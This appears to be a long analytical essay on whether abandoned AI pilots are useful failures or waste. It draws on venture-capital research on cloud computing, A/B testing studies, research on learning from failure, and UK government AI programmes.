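Okta tried about 120 pilots and features in two years and scrapped half of them, a record that looks healthy by these standards. If every item it kept were a success, each would need to return only twice the cost of an average attempt for Okta to break even. Eric Kelleher, Okta's president, told Business Insider that AI had "increased the pace of what's possible", according to Briefly.

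But a project that a company keeps doesn't necessarily make money. Okta's count combines internal pilots with product features, and a feature can stay in a product for years without attracting a single customer. Some of the 60 surviving projects may also be too new to have failed yet. The published figures don't include what the 120 attempts cost, how long the failed ones ran or what the surviving ones earn. Okta abandoned about half its projects, so a few more cancellations would put it among the companies that, by S&P Global's measure, abandon most of theirs.

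Johnson & Johnson, the American health-care company, spread its early AI efforts across some 900 projects and later cut them to less than a tenth of that number. It made its business units responsible for financial returns and concentrated on larger projects, including some in drug discovery. The company would count as a failure in a survey of abandoned projects, but the cut could equally mean that managers had learned which projects deserved more money.

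Whether the 900 projects were worth starting depends on what they cost. If the average was $20,000, the company spent $18 million, and the 90 surviving projects would have to return $200,000 each to cover it. If the average was $200,000, the company spent $180 million, and each would have to return $2 million. A large drug company could plausibly manage either, though the second would be much harder. The count of 900 also doesn't distinguish working pilots from ideas that barely got started, or failed projects from duplicates. Dropping 50 versions of the same chatbot saves money, but a company that had kept a list of its projects could have avoided paying for most of them.

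### The data that would settle it

Four kinds of data would do much more than a failure rate to separate useful failures from waste:

- What each dropped project cost, including the time of the staff who worked on it.
- How long the company kept paying after it had enough evidence to stop.
- What the surviving projects earned, after the costs of rolling them out and running them.
- Which parts of the dropped projects the company used again, and what that saved.

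How quickly a company stops failing projects can matter as much as its success rate. In the portfolio that makes $1 million from 100 pilots, 95 projects fail. If each of those 95 runs for one extra month at a cost of $10,000, the company spends another $950,000 and loses nearly all of its profit. If each runs for two extra months, the company makes a loss, though its failure rate is still 95%.

Total spending alone doesn't show whether pilots were a waste either. ISG found that companies had spent an average of $1.3 million on AI initiatives. That would pay for 65 pilots like the freight company's or for three large projects, but three projects give a company far fewer chances to find a success. Reuse is the easiest of the four to exaggerate, so a company should count it only when a later project has saved money by reusing something from an earlier one.

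Even with all four, a company would not know how many good projects it had dropped by mistake. The headline figures don't count these either, so a high abandonment rate could mean that managers are wasting money on bad ideas, stopping bad ideas promptly, or giving up on good ones. A very low rate could come from careful selection or from managers who never stop anything.

The reasons companies abandon projects are often more informative than the rate at which they do. In S&P Global's survey, 54% of organisations with below-average failure rates considered data availability when choosing projects, compared with 42% of those with above-average rates. This is only a correlation, but a company can often check its data without paying for a pilot. A fifth of respondents also said a shortage of cybersecurity skills had caused a project to fail or be cancelled. A company learns little from such a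 failure about whether the AI would have worked.

SnapLogic's "unclear business value" could describe either a useful failure or a wasteful one. Some of those companies may have run a fair test and found no benefit worth paying for, while others may never have decided what benefit they were looking for. A health-care AI leader interviewed by Deloitte had seen a similar problem many times, with people starting pilots but often having no answer when asked how they would scale up a success.

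## What changes when experiments become cheaper?

When tests become cheaper, investors try more projects and more of them fail, but the ones that succeed can be worth more. The best evidence comes from outside AI. In 2006 Amazon began renting out storage and computing power in small amounts, so a new internet company no longer had to buy servers before knowing whether anyone wanted its product.

Renting servers still cost more per unit of computing than owning them. Dropbox kept its users' files on Amazon's servers until 2015 and moved them to its own after it had grown. Renting mainly made it cheaper to find out whether a company would ever need its own servers, so it is a good test of the two-stage model.

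### What rented computing did to venture capital

Ewens and colleagues treated Amazon's launch of rented computing as a natural experiment, an outside event that affects some people and not others. Their data cover 8,961 startups that received their first venture funding between 2002 and 2010, from 2,815 investors. They separated the industries that stood to gain from it, such as software, media and online retail, from those that didn't, such as drugs, semiconductors and energy. They compared how much each group changed after the launch, so that a general boom in venture capital would not distort the result.

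First funding rounds shrank by about 20% in the affected industries, relative to the others. Later rounds did not shrink, and startups that survived for three years had raised as much in total as before. The number of startups receiving a first investment each year rose from about 375 to more than 700 in the affected industries, and from about 350 to 450 elsewhere.

More of these startups failed, and fewer raised a second round of funding. But those that did had gained 15% to 20% more in value since the first round than similar startups in unaffected industries.

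Another change in the same industries at the same time could have affected the results. Leaving out 2009, the worst year of the financial crisis, made no real difference, and neither did leaving out companies that made mobile apps. Free open-source software may have contributed, but it would also have done so largely by making startups cheaper to test.

### Long shots or just worse ideas?

More failures could mean that investors had lowered their standards. Ewens and colleagues used the step-up, the rise in value between funding rounds, to distinguish long shots from projects that were just worse.

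The startup from the two-stage example best illustrates their reasoning. It had a 20% chance of being worth $30 million, so it was worth $6 million at first, and good news multiplied its value by five. The table compares it with two weaker startups.

| | Chance of good news | Value after good news | Value when first funded | Step-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original startup | 20% | $30 million | $6 million | 5 times |
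| Long shot | 10% | $30 million | $3 million | 10 times |
| Worse startup | 20% | $15 million | $3 million | 5 times |

Neither of the weaker startups is worth a first round of $4 million, but both are worth one of $2 million, so a cheaper first round could bring in either kind. If it mostly brought in worse startups, the average step-up and the share that failed after the first round would stay about the same. Both actually rose, as they would if the cheaper round mostly brought in long shots.

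The new founders were also younger and less likely to have started a company before. That fits either explanation, but the step-ups were especially high for these founders. Competition between investors is a less likely cause, because it would have raised first-round prices and made the step-ups smaller.

In this example, 92% of startups like the original fail, compared with 96% of the long shots. A company whose AI pilots become cheaper should also expect a larger share of them to fail, even if its managers choose as carefully as before. The higher failure rate is good news only if some of the extra projects pay unusually well. If the company gets more failures and no larger successes, it has probably added worse projects.

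### What investors gave up

Investors could fund more startups with the same money, but they had no more time to supervise them. After 2006, investors in the affected industries were 14% to 21% less likely to take a board seat when they first funded a startup. They were supervising less just as they began to back founders who probably needed more advice. Ewens and colleagues suggest that this gap helps explain the rise of accelerators, programmes that mentor many young startups at once.

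When a company goes from five AI pilots to fifty, the software may cost very little, but somebody who understands the work still has to set up each trial and read the results.

Cheap tests also shifted investment towards fields where tests are quick. Other industries still received a growing number of new investments, but a smaller share of the total. An investor can learn within months whether people like a website, whereas a cancer therapy or a new energy technology may take many years and far more money to judge. Companies could develop the same preference with AI, choosing projects that show a result within a month over more valuable ones that take a year.

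### Has AI made experiments cheaper too?

People who build software with AI say that experiments now take much less time. Cat Wu works on Claude Code, Anthropic's AI tool for programmers. She told Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, that the time between having an idea and building it, once six to twelve months, had fallen to "maybe even a week". *AI at the Speed of Prompting*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes projects shrinking from months to days and recommends trying many of them because "each throw is inexpensive". These are practitioners' statements, not measurements, and Wu's employer sells the tool she was describing.

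Santoro and colleagues studied nine startups and found that generative AI can make experiments cheaper, shorten the time from idea to test and let a company run several tests at once. Their study is one of 112 articles that Lu, Zhao and Zheng (2026) review in *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship*.

Larger datasets show smaller effects, partly because they are older. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code and applied it to the public work of 200,000 programmers. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 30% of the Python functions (small units of code) that American programmers contributed. They estimate that programmers at that level of use submit 2.4% more changes than they would without AI.

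The same programmers also used 2.2% more libraries (packages of ready-made code, for example for drawing charts) that were new to them, and 3.5% more new combinations of libraries. This suggests that AI encourages people to explore as well as to produce more, but Daniotti and colleagues warn that they did not design the study mainly to establish cause and effect. Their data also end before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, so we can learn little from them about tools that can build a whole feature.

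Entry has grown much faster than these figures suggest. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (Kim, Kang and Song, 2026) examined 160,143 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present new software products and others vote on them. Launches rose by 40% in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, and by 2025 were nearly twice their earlier level. People working alone accounted for a disproportionate share of the growth, especially in fields such as finance software where teams had been more common.

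Most of these launches were brief experiments. The share of solo products updated within a year fell from 4.9% to 3%, but the number of products that people keep working on may still have grown. If solo launches doubled while the rate fell this much, about a fifth more products would get an update.

So far, the results from AI look less encouraging than those from cloud computing. Teams' share of Product Hunt's daily top ten rose from 50% to 53%, even though solo founders drove the growth in launches. If the extra solo products had included many successful long shots, solo founders' share of the top ten should have grown.

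The ranking isn't conclusive, though, because it has ten top places however many products launch. The number of excellent products could have doubled without changing it. It also measures enthusiasm around a launch rather than later profit. The data end in July 2025, before more capable tools came out.

It is also unclear whether people are testing more varied ideas. Kim and colleagues found that the products' combinations of category labels became more unusual, particularly among solo founders. But Lu and colleagues describe another study of Product Hunt, by Cheng and Gao, in which the share of distinctive launches fell from 25% to 16% after ChatGPT's release. The results may differ because the studies measured distinctiveness differently, since a product can have a rare set of labels and still resemble many others. Variety matters because similar prototypes, like pilots that share an AI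 model, are likely to fail together.

### Why a good demo proves less than it did

A sceptic could accept all of this evidence and still object that AI has made only the least informative part of an experiment cheap. In ordinary software, a convincing demo used to come fairly late because the team first had to decide how the system would store records, handle errors and connect to other programs. A working demo was therefore evidence that the team had solved some hard problems.

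With generative AI, someone can build a plausible prototype in an afternoon, then spend months trying to make it reliable. In this *inverted development curve*, most of the difficult work comes after the fast early progress has already excited managers.

O'Reilly's *Escaping POC Purgatory*, an article by consultants who help companies build AI systems, describes a composite of several real projects. An education startup builds a tool that answers students' questions, using about 100 lines of code. The team tries different models and instructions and judges the answers by feel, without having decided what a good answer is. It learns that the tool is good at questions about course content but worse at questions about course timelines only after staff label the answers one by one. The consultants say this kind of trouble arises because a language model can give different answers to the same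 question, and a small change in wording can produce a very different answer.

Practitioners interviewed for *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) also said they had to keep working on reliability because new problems kept appearing. One said that accuracy improved, "but at some point we just had to settle". The interviews help explain the problem, but there were too few to show how common it is.

*RTP-LLM* (2026) reports how long Alibaba's engineers take to adapt their systems to new AI models. They got three recent models running correctly in one to three days each and a fourth in about a week, but a model was usually ready for customers 14 to 28 days after its release. These engineers do this job repeatedly and have an established process, so a company building its first AI system may well face a much longer gap between getting it running and having it ready for customers.

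A demo can prove little, as the insurer's claims system shows. As before, suppose that 20 out of 100 such systems would work. The other 80 have a flaw that makes them badly mishandle one claim in 100. In a demo on 20 claims, a flawed system has an 82% chance of making no mistakes (0.99^20). About 65 of the 80 flawed systems would therefore give a perfect demo, along with all 20 good ones.

A perfect demo raises the estimated chance that the system works from 20% to only about 23%. The insurer needs at least 25% to justify a roll-out, so even a perfect demo should not persuade it to go ahead.

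The demo would have been better evidence that the system worked if building it had taken months and exposed most of the flawed systems along the way. If three-quarters of the 80 flawed systems had failed before the demo, 20 flawed and 20 good ones would have remained, so a system that reached a demo would have had a 50% chance of working.

A trial on 500 claims would restore the missing evidence, because on average fewer than one of the 80 flawed systems would get through it without a mistake. But checking those claims at ten minutes each would take one person 83 hours, or about two weeks of work, however quickly AI wrote the prototype.

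A small loss of accuracy can cancel out a large saving on the prototype. Suppose building the system accounts for half of the insurer's £20,000 pilot, and AI cuts that cost by 90%, saving £9,000. Each percentage point of accuracy was worth £7,000 in the earlier example, so if the insurer also shortens the trial and the trial's accuracy falls from 80% to 78%, the insurer loses £14,000 and ends up worse off. It would do better to spend some of the saving on checking more claims.

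People also tend to be too generous when they judge AI's work. In a problem-solving study by Krupp and colleagues, cited by Lu and colleagues, participants accepted more than half of the AI's wrong answers as correct. *Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) argues that fluent writing makes weak ideas look better than they are, which leads companies to approve too many of them. A polished demo could easily mislead its audience in the same way. The paper recommends putting all ideas into the same plain format and hiding who wrote them.

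One remedy is to measure whether people keep using a system after the novelty wears off. Wu told Willison that her team gives new features to Anthropic's employees first, and releases them to the public only if enough employees keep using them. This suits a company whose staff resemble its customers. The insurer would still have to check its claims, because staff may keep using a system that makes rare but serious mistakes.

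### Many small tests or a few large ones?

When experiments become cheaper, a company can test more ideas or test the same number more thoroughly. Internet companies have studied this choice closely because they run thousands of *A/B tests*, in which some users see a new version of a page, others see the old one, and the company compares the results.

*A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) finds that how a company should divide a limited number of users among its ideas depends on whether most of the gains come from ordinary improvements or from a few enormous ones.

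Suppose an online shop can run tests on 10,000 customers. A test on all of them can detect a 2% increase in sales, while a test on 100 can detect only increases of 20% or more, because making a test ten times as precise takes 100 times as many people. If the shop's best ideas add 3%, a hundred small tests will miss them all, so it should run one large test. If one idea in a hundred adds 30%, the small tests will probably find it, while a single large test has only a 1% chance of including it. With so many small tests, a few useless ideas will look good by luck, so the shop should retest the apparent winners.

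In the model, the choice between a few large tests and many small ones depends on how quickly improvements become rarer as they get larger. If the chance of an improvement larger than *s* is proportional to 1/*s*^α, the dividing line is α = 3, where improvements twice as large are eight times as rare. A few large tests are best when α is above 3, but below that, large successes are common enough (a "fat tail") that many small tests are better.

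A preliminary version, *A/B Testing* (2018), estimated α from about 1,500 experiments on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. For the main measure, how often users found what they were looking for, α was about 1.15, so improvements twice as large were only a little more than twice as rare. Most ideas changed almost nothing, but the largest measured gain was 1.5%, and people in the industry value a 1% gain at hundreds of millions of dollars.

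Bing's average test involved about 20 million users. Azevedo and colleagues concluded that Bing would gain by testing more ideas, each on fewer users. It could run 20% more experiments if it stopped rejecting ideas before testing them. But they warned against applying the result to smaller or newer products without similar data.

AI pilots differ from A/B tests in ways that often favour fewer, larger trials. In the model, testing another idea requires only users, whereas an AI pilot may also need a security review, data access and staff training. A company can't usually turn one £20,000 pilot into ten £2,000 pilots, because it has to pay many of these costs for each pilot.

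The possible gains may also be limited, as they are for the freight company's quoting tool. A company looking for a new AI product has more reason to run many small tests, since one product could earn more than all the others combined. But small tests are much better at finding large gains than at ruling out rare disasters, so the company should test the winning product more thoroughly before relying on it.

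Testing more ideas can also make a good result less trustworthy, if the extra ideas are worse. Kohavi's *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* reports that about one idea in three worked at Microsoft, and that a statistically significant success there had an 89% chance of being real. If only one idea in 500 had worked, that chance would have been 3.1%. These figures fit a test that passes 80% of the ideas that work and 5% of those that don't.

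A company can improve its odds by choosing better ideas to test. Kohavi points out that a feature is more likely to work if a company that is careful with statistics has already introduced it. The same should hold for AI systems, although a company that only copies others will find few long shots.

### What happened to startups that tested more

Evidence from startups suggests that frequent testing helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. *Experimentation and Start-up Performance* (Koning, Hasan and Chatterji, 2022) studied technology startups that adopted A/B testing software. Their performance improved by 30% to 100% after a year of use. They also developed more new products, and failed faster when their prospects looked poor.

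The 2019 working paper, *Experimentation and Startup Performance*, gave a much lower estimate. It tracked weekly visits to the websites of 35,918 startups between 2015 and 2018. Startups with testing software had 280% more page views than those without it, but mostly because more successful startups were more likely to adopt the software. The gain fell to 46% when the researchers compared each startup with its own past, to about 12% when they also accounted for other technology the startups had added, and finally to 8.5% when they allowed for differences in how fast the startups were already growing.

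Nobody assigned the software at random, so even the lower figures may include the effects of other changes, such as a better manager. Still, page views were not rising unusually fast before the startups adopted the software, and the gains took about a year to appear. A company that judges its testing programme after three months may therefore give up too early.

Testing made both very good and very bad results more common. Startups that adopted it became more likely to have weeks with over 100,000 page views, but also more likely to have weeks with none, which the researchers treated as a sign of failure. The older startups were more likely to grow and the younger ones to fail. This is what one would expect if testing helps companies with a good product improve it and helps the others see that they should stop.

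Despite the apparent benefits, only about 17% of the startups used A/B testing software at any point in the three years. Price was part of the reason, since hundreds stopped when Optimizely, the most popular supplier, ended its free plan. But Koning and colleagues stress that the software lowers only the cost of running a test, and a company still has to come up with good ideas and act on the results. Startups whose founders had worked at other startups gained more page views from the software, although the evidence for this was modest.

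AI seems to need the same kind of support. In *Artificial Intelligence, Lean Startup Method, and Product Innovations*, Wang and Wu (2025) studied 1,800 Chinese startups between 2011 and 2020. Those that combined AI with lean-startup testing developed more products in less time, while those that adopted only one of the two gained little. AI used to search for new opportunities worked best with prototypes and helped startups create new products, while AI used to refine existing processes worked best with A/B tests and helped them improve existing products.

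Those startups used older forms of AI, which could not build a prototype from a written request. Today's tools make prototypes much easier to produce, so a company without a good way to test them may end up with more prototypes than it can judge.

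## What does an abandoned AI project leave behind?

Knowledge about the work itself, such as how staff do a task and what a correct result looks like, usually stays useful longest after an AI project is abandoned. Anything staff wrote to suit a particular AI model becomes outdated much faster.

Suppose the insurer tries its claims-sorting system for a month and then drops it. The table lists what the insurer might keep. The lifetimes are rough judgements.

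| What remains | What makes it out of date | Likely useful life |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on the use case | A change in whatever caused the failure | Months if the model was too weak, years if there was little to gain |
| Cleaned data | New forms, products or record systems | A year or more |
| Test cases with known answers | New rules or new kinds of claim | Years, with some upkeep |
| Map of the workflow | A reorganisation | Years |
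| Security and legal approvals | A new supplier or a new use of the data | Often until the contract ends |
| Staff skill | Staff leaving, or very different tools | As long as the staff stay |
| Code that connects to the insurer's records | A new record system | Years |
| Prompts and workarounds | A new model | Months |

How long a verdict on an abandoned project holds depends on the reason for it. "AI can't sort our claims" may be false by next year if the problem was that the model couldn't read handwriting, but if staff already sort each claim in a few seconds, the verdict will hold however good the models become.

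Cleaned data goes out of date as new claims arrive, so the insurer gains most if it fixes the problem at the source. If it changes its claim form so that customers can't leave out their policy number, every later project benefits, including those without AI. A cleaned copy made only for the pilot is much less useful, and privacy law may require the insurer to delete it.

A workflow map can also be useful without AI. If senior clerks had to write down their surcharge rules for the freight company's pilot, the company can use those rules to train new clerks even if it never tries another AI tool.

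Approvals are harder to carry over. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the welfare system, requires AI suppliers to provide security evidence at purchase and keeps checking throughout the contract, according to a written answer in UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). A new supplier would presumably have to provide its own evidence. The department could still reuse its own work, such as its list of questions or its analysis of who may see which data.

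People take the skills they gained with them when they leave, so if contractors ran the pilot, most of those skills may be lost when it ends. Some skills also stay useful longer than others. A clerk who has learned to spot fluent but wrong answers can do so with any model, while one who has learned which phrases get good results from a particular model may soon have to start again.

Old code can be useful even if nobody runs it again. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, told Willison that he now favours rewriting software, which programmers have traditionally avoided, as long as there are good tests to check the new version. He pointed out that existing code serves as a specification, and may be the only one a company has. A later team could therefore learn from a dropped project's code which special cases the first team found, even if they replace every line.

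### Why test cases outlive prompts

The Claude Code team deals with new models more often than almost anyone. Cat Wu told Willison that the team keeps adding to its test sets mainly so that each new model can be a "drop-in replacement" for the last. When a new model arrives, the team runs the whole set to check that it does better than the old one.

When a code change causes an incident, the team also adds the change to the set it uses to test its automated code reviewer. It turns user complaints into tests too, such as complaints that Claude Code tells people to go to sleep, or finishes two parts of a five-part job and asks whether to continue. Wu said the tests still don't cover everything.

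The team's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every request, became outdated much faster. The team cut it by 80% for its newest models. Models from around the time of Claude Opus 4 had needed many examples, but newer ones did better without them because their own ideas were better than the examples. The team also removed many prohibitions, which could confuse a model when they conflicted with a user's request. One instruction had told the model always to check its work after changing what users see on screen, which made sense for a new feature but was wasteful for a one-word change.

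Older models still get the full prompt, so the long version was reasonable when the team wrote it, but it stopped being useful for the newest models after about a year. The tests remained useful, because the team needed many of them to find out which instructions it could remove.

Claude Code is a successful product with a large company behind it, and few abandoned pilots will leave anything as thorough. But even a small set of checked examples can save a lot of work. Checking 500 claims took the insurer about 83 hours. If staff recorded the correct answer to each one, they can test another system on the same claims and let a computer compare the answers. If a tenth of the claims go out of date each year, updating them takes about eight hours. If the insurer kept only the old system's final score, it has to repeat all 83 hours of checking.

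Reusing an abandoned project's test cases works best for tasks with a single right answer, such as sorting claims. If an AI system writes letters to customers, somebody still has to read the new letters, although they can use a collection of past mistakes to know what to look for. A set of 500 ordinary claims may also contain none of the rare ones that cause the most trouble.

### Do organisations learn from their own failures?

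None of this is useful unless someone goes back to it. Researchers have studied whether organisations do better after they fail, and the results are less encouraging than the slogans about failure suggest.

In *Fail Often, Fail Big, and Fail Fast?*, Khanna, Guler and Nerkar (2016) studied small failures at 97 drug companies between 1980 and 2002. They counted a failure whenever a company let a patent lapse instead of paying a fairly small renewal fee. The companies had let about 36% of the 156,267 patents lapse by 2002 (UNC Kenan-Flagler, *A prescription for innovation*). After these failures, they produced fewer new patents, but these tended to be better, judged by how often later patents cited them. Quality rose more when companies gave up patents early or gave up ones that others had cited often.

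This fits the idea that companies learn from small failures, but a lapsed patent is only a rough stand-in for a failed experiment. Managers who became more selective for some other reason would also drop more old patents and file fewer, better new ones. The researchers' interviews suggest any learning was slow. Scientists said one lapsed patent meant little to them, though several lapses might change what they worked on. The lawyers who decided which patents to drop often worked far from the laboratories.

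Other drug development research is less favourable to small failures. *The Impact of Failure and Success Experience on Drug Development* found that biotech firms pay too little attention to less noticeable failures, and recommended that managers study cheap failures before they face an expensive one.

Rocket launches provide a more dramatic test because their failures are hard to overlook. *Failing to learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) examined launches between 1957 and 2004 and found that organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and remembered the lessons for longer. *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (University of Colorado Denver, 2010) reports Desai's example of two space shuttle flights. On an Atlantis flight, a piece of insulation broke off and damaged a booster, but the mission succeeded and little investigation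 followed. Soon afterwards, another piece broke off during the launch of Columbia, which led to the loss of the shuttle and its crew of seven. Investigators then recommended 29 changes.

Desai advised studying near misses instead of waiting for a disaster. For the freight company, a near miss would be a wrong quote that a clerk caught just before it reached a customer.

The statistical evidence for learning from failure may be weaker than it looks. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) tested a common method that uses an organisation's past successes and failures to predict its next result. They generated random data in which every attempt had the same 1% chance of failing, so there was nothing to learn. The results still showed strong signs of learning from failure.

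The problem arises because the number of past successes keeps rising between failures while the number of past failures stays the same, and each such stretch ends with a failure. A long record of success therefore seems to lead to failure, which makes past failures look helpful.

Bennett and Snyder list Madsen and Desai's study among those that used this method, but they don't claim to have refuted it, because its other adjustments may have reduced the problem. They used a safer method on about 111,000 American liver transplants and found little evidence of learning. If anything, after one patient died within a day, the next patient at the same centre was slightly more likely to die within a day as well.

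### Why other people's failures can be easier to learn from

Part of the difficulty may be psychological. *Not Learning From Failure* (Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach, 2019) reports five experiments with 1,674 people. Participants answered questions with two possible answers and were then told whether they were right. Either response revealed the correct answer, yet people who were told they were wrong did worse on a later test.

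*Do We Really Learn From Our Mistakes?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes one version in which telemarketers guessed whether poor customer service costs American companies about $60 billion or $90 billion a year. Those who learned that they had guessed wrong were less likely to know the answer later. The researchers think failure hurts people's self-esteem, so they stop paying attention. People who watched somebody else answer learned just as much from that person's wrong answers as from the right ones.

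Later experiments found the same effect but also ways to remove it. Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021) tested 520 people in *Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing*. The effect was large when participants earned 50 cents for each correct answer, but there was no clear effect when they started with the full amount and lost 50 cents for each wrong one, though the payments came to the same. Showing people the correct answer also seemed to help, but the evidence was weaker. In the six experiments in *Learning from failure* (2024), with 1,306 people, the effect disappeared and sometimes reversed when brief instruction followed the failure.

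Researchers also dispute what the original task measured. Someone who ignores the feedback and repeats their first answer is marked correct if that answer was right and incorrect if it was wrong, so they appear to have learned from success but not from failure. *Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)* shows that this habit can produce the same pattern without any difference in learning. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach responded in *Reply to “A Tendency to Answer Consistently Can Generate Apparent Failures”* that the habit explains some results of this kind but not their original ones.

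A short quiz is also very different from a failed project, whose team may spend weeks discussing what went wrong. Still, the experiments suggest two easy precautions. A company can ask someone outside the team to help write up a dropped project, and the write-up can include what the right result would have been. For the freight company, the second precaution means keeping the correct surcharge next to each wrong one.

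The best evidence that companies learn from each other's failures comes from drug trials. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) followed 10,639 projects between 1997 and 2014 in phase II, usually the first major test of whether a drug works. He looked at what companies did in the six months after a rival announced it had dropped a drug.

When a rival's drug failed, the chance that a company would drop its own project more than doubled if both drugs treated the same disease in the same biological way. If the rival's drug worked in the same way but treated a different disease, the chance rose by about 17%. A rival's failure with the same disease but a different approach made no difference on average. Companies therefore reacted mainly to what they learned about the technology from the failure, even though they also had one fewer competitor.

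In 2018, for example, the drug company Incyte announced the failure of a cancer drug. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of a similar drug, citing Incyte's failure as a reason, and Bristol-Myers ended three trials. Krieger estimates that if companies had not learned from competitors' failures in this way, they would have spent more than $2 billion on continuing phase II trials.

These companies changed their decisions, but Krieger's data can't show that they were right to, and some of the drugs they dropped may have worked. Only about 1.2% of projects ended in a typical quarter, and even twice that rate is low, so most companies carried on anyway. Companies with drugs in phase III, the last stage of trials, didn't react to phase II failures, probably because they already had better evidence of their own.

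It is harder to learn from a rival's abandoned AI pilot than from a rival's failed drug. Drug companies often announce failures publicly, and outsiders can tell which other drugs work the same way. A company that drops an AI tool usually has no reason to tell its rivals, and even if they found out, they might not know whether their own tool runs on the same model.

The organisation that pays for a failure may not be the one that benefits from it. *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment* (Frankel, Krieger and colleagues, 2025) found that novel drug candidates are more likely than incremental ones to inspire successful drugs later. But Chicago Booth's *Why new drugs are worth pursuing even when they fail* gives an example of a rival benefiting. In the late 1970s, the Japanese company Sankyo tested a statin that failed in animals, and Merck went on to develop the first approved statin. Similarly,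 when a company pilots a vendor's AI tool, the vendor could gain the most, since it sees the mistakes and keeps the software.

### What the British government kept

British government departments have good reason to tell each other about their failures, because they don't compete for customers. By early 2025, the Department for Work and Pensions had dropped several AI prototypes for the welfare system, including Aigent, which officials had hoped would speed up disability payments. In The Independent, a government spokesperson defended such projects as deliberately short and said "the learning from them can be used in the future".

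That may well be a fair defence of running them, but it doesn't show that anyone has used what was learned. Laura Gilbert, who directed the government's Incubator for AI, had written more frankly in December 2024 of "abundant blockers, frustrations and false starts", but another team would need to know what the blockers were.

In May 2026 a DWP employee, Marlon Woodley, won a civil service competition with a proposal for an AI assistant to help caseworkers make decisions faster and with fewer errors. According to Think Digital Partners' *DWP benefits AI tool wins Civil Service innovation challenge* (2026), the technology company NTT DATA will contribute £50,000 of technical support. Aigent, a dropped prototype with a similar aim, could have left Woodley test cases, a description of how caseworkers reach decisions and an explanation of why it ended. Outsiders can't tell whether it left any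 of these, or how much the dropped prototypes cost.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) seems to have trouble passing on what it learns. In October 2026 the National Audit Office looked at six examples of innovation there, including the use of AI in child maintenance and staff training. Its report, *DWP's approach to innovation*, concluded that the department was experimenting in valuable ways but had more to do to share what it learned across the organisation.

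More information is available about the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars, a collection of projects in areas such as health, education and justice. Government Digital Service's *The Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2025) presented them as a way to "test and learn", and the official page, *AI Exemplars programme*, included a promise to learn from "both successes and failures".

Ten months later, the Government Digital Service reviewed the results in *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026). Some projects had reached real use, including tools that had summarised more than 150,000 probation meetings. But moving beyond pilots was slow, and teams often had trouble showing early value, buying what they needed and getting their data ready. Departments had also repeatedly done similar work in parallel, which suggests they weren't sharing enough while the projects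 were running.

The government did set up ways to share lessons. According to its roadmap page, *Prime Minister's AI Exemplars*, it put guidance on an internal AI knowledge hub in December 2025, and a trial of expert support for one of the projects produced "reusable lessons". The Project Delivery Profession, which represents the government's project managers, identified more than 20 AI pilots and held "Show and Tell" events where people could describe what they had learned. These efforts make learning possible, but counting documents or events can't show whether another team did anything differently.

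In the Exemplars review, the Government Digital Service says the projects laid foundations for a national AI tutoring programme and for more investment in AI tools that help the NHS read scans. Those decisions built on projects that had gone well. The clearest response to disappointing results was to support fewer, larger projects and tackle shared obstacles once for everybody.

That is a real change with a stated reason, although it's too early to know whether it was the right one. But the agency didn't name any abandoned projects, so readers can't tell what those projects contributed. It may have had little incentive to name them. Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned in *Rewiring the state* (2026) that the government's hype about digital savings encourages civil servants to believe they will be rewarded for over-optimism instead of honesty.

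Some companies try to remove the stigma of failure. At Taskrabbit, which connects people with workers for odd jobs, the chief executive asks staff to describe their AI flops at company meetings, in a segment called "Nailed it, Failed it" (Stoller, 2025, *Why AI failures are worth talking about*). This probably makes people more willing to admit failures, but they also need to tell the colleague who is about to choose the next tool.

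### Which later decision did it change?

Anyone who says a failed project taught them something should be able to name a later decision that it changed. NewLink could do this, because it stopped a particular trial and explained why. The decision can be small, such as turning down a similar proposal, adding a condition to a contract, or testing a risky part of the next project first.

A lesson may not be needed for a year or two, so it can be too early to apply the test when a project ends. A manager can name in advance who will use the finding and for which decision, such as a software contract renewal next March. A reviewer can then check in April whether the finding was used. Sometimes only several failures together will change anything, as with the scientists whose patents lapsed, so it can be fairer to apply the test to a group of projects than to each one.

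People can also easily invent a connection afterwards, so the reviewer should ask what the company would have done without the project. Suppose the freight company buys another quoting tool and refuses to pay until the vendor has loaded the surcharge table and the tool has passed a test on 200 old quotes. The manager can fairly say the company learned from the failed pilot if she added these conditions because of the mistakes her clerks had found. If the company's standard contract already required them, the pilot had no effect on the terms.

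## Should an organisation deploy now, run a pilot or wait for better models?

Instead of running a pilot, the freight company could have signed for all twelve offices at once, or left quoting to its clerks for another year and then looked at the AI tools on sale. Deploying at once makes sense when a company's system already earns more than it costs and can switch to better models later without much new work. Waiting makes sense when the company would learn little from a trial today. A pilot makes most sense when current models aren't good enough to justify a roll-out, but the company can learn things from them that will still be useful with better ones.

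### Why expected progress can delay adoption

Long before generative AI, economists noticed that companies put off buying good technology when they expected something better. Nathan Rosenberg made this argument in a 1976 paper, later reprinted as *On technological expectations* (1983). He pointed out that expecting a better machine can explain why a company ignores a profitable new one, a choice that may otherwise look irrational.

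Suppose the insurer can install a claims system for £500,000 that saves £30,000 a month. It expects that in six months it could buy a version that saves £50,000 a month for the same price. Over five years, ignoring interest, installing today's system and keeping it would gain £1.3 million. Installing it and then replacing it with the new one at full price after six months would gain £1.88 million. Waiting for the new one would gain £2.2 million, so the insurer should wait, even though today's system would pay for itself in 17 months.

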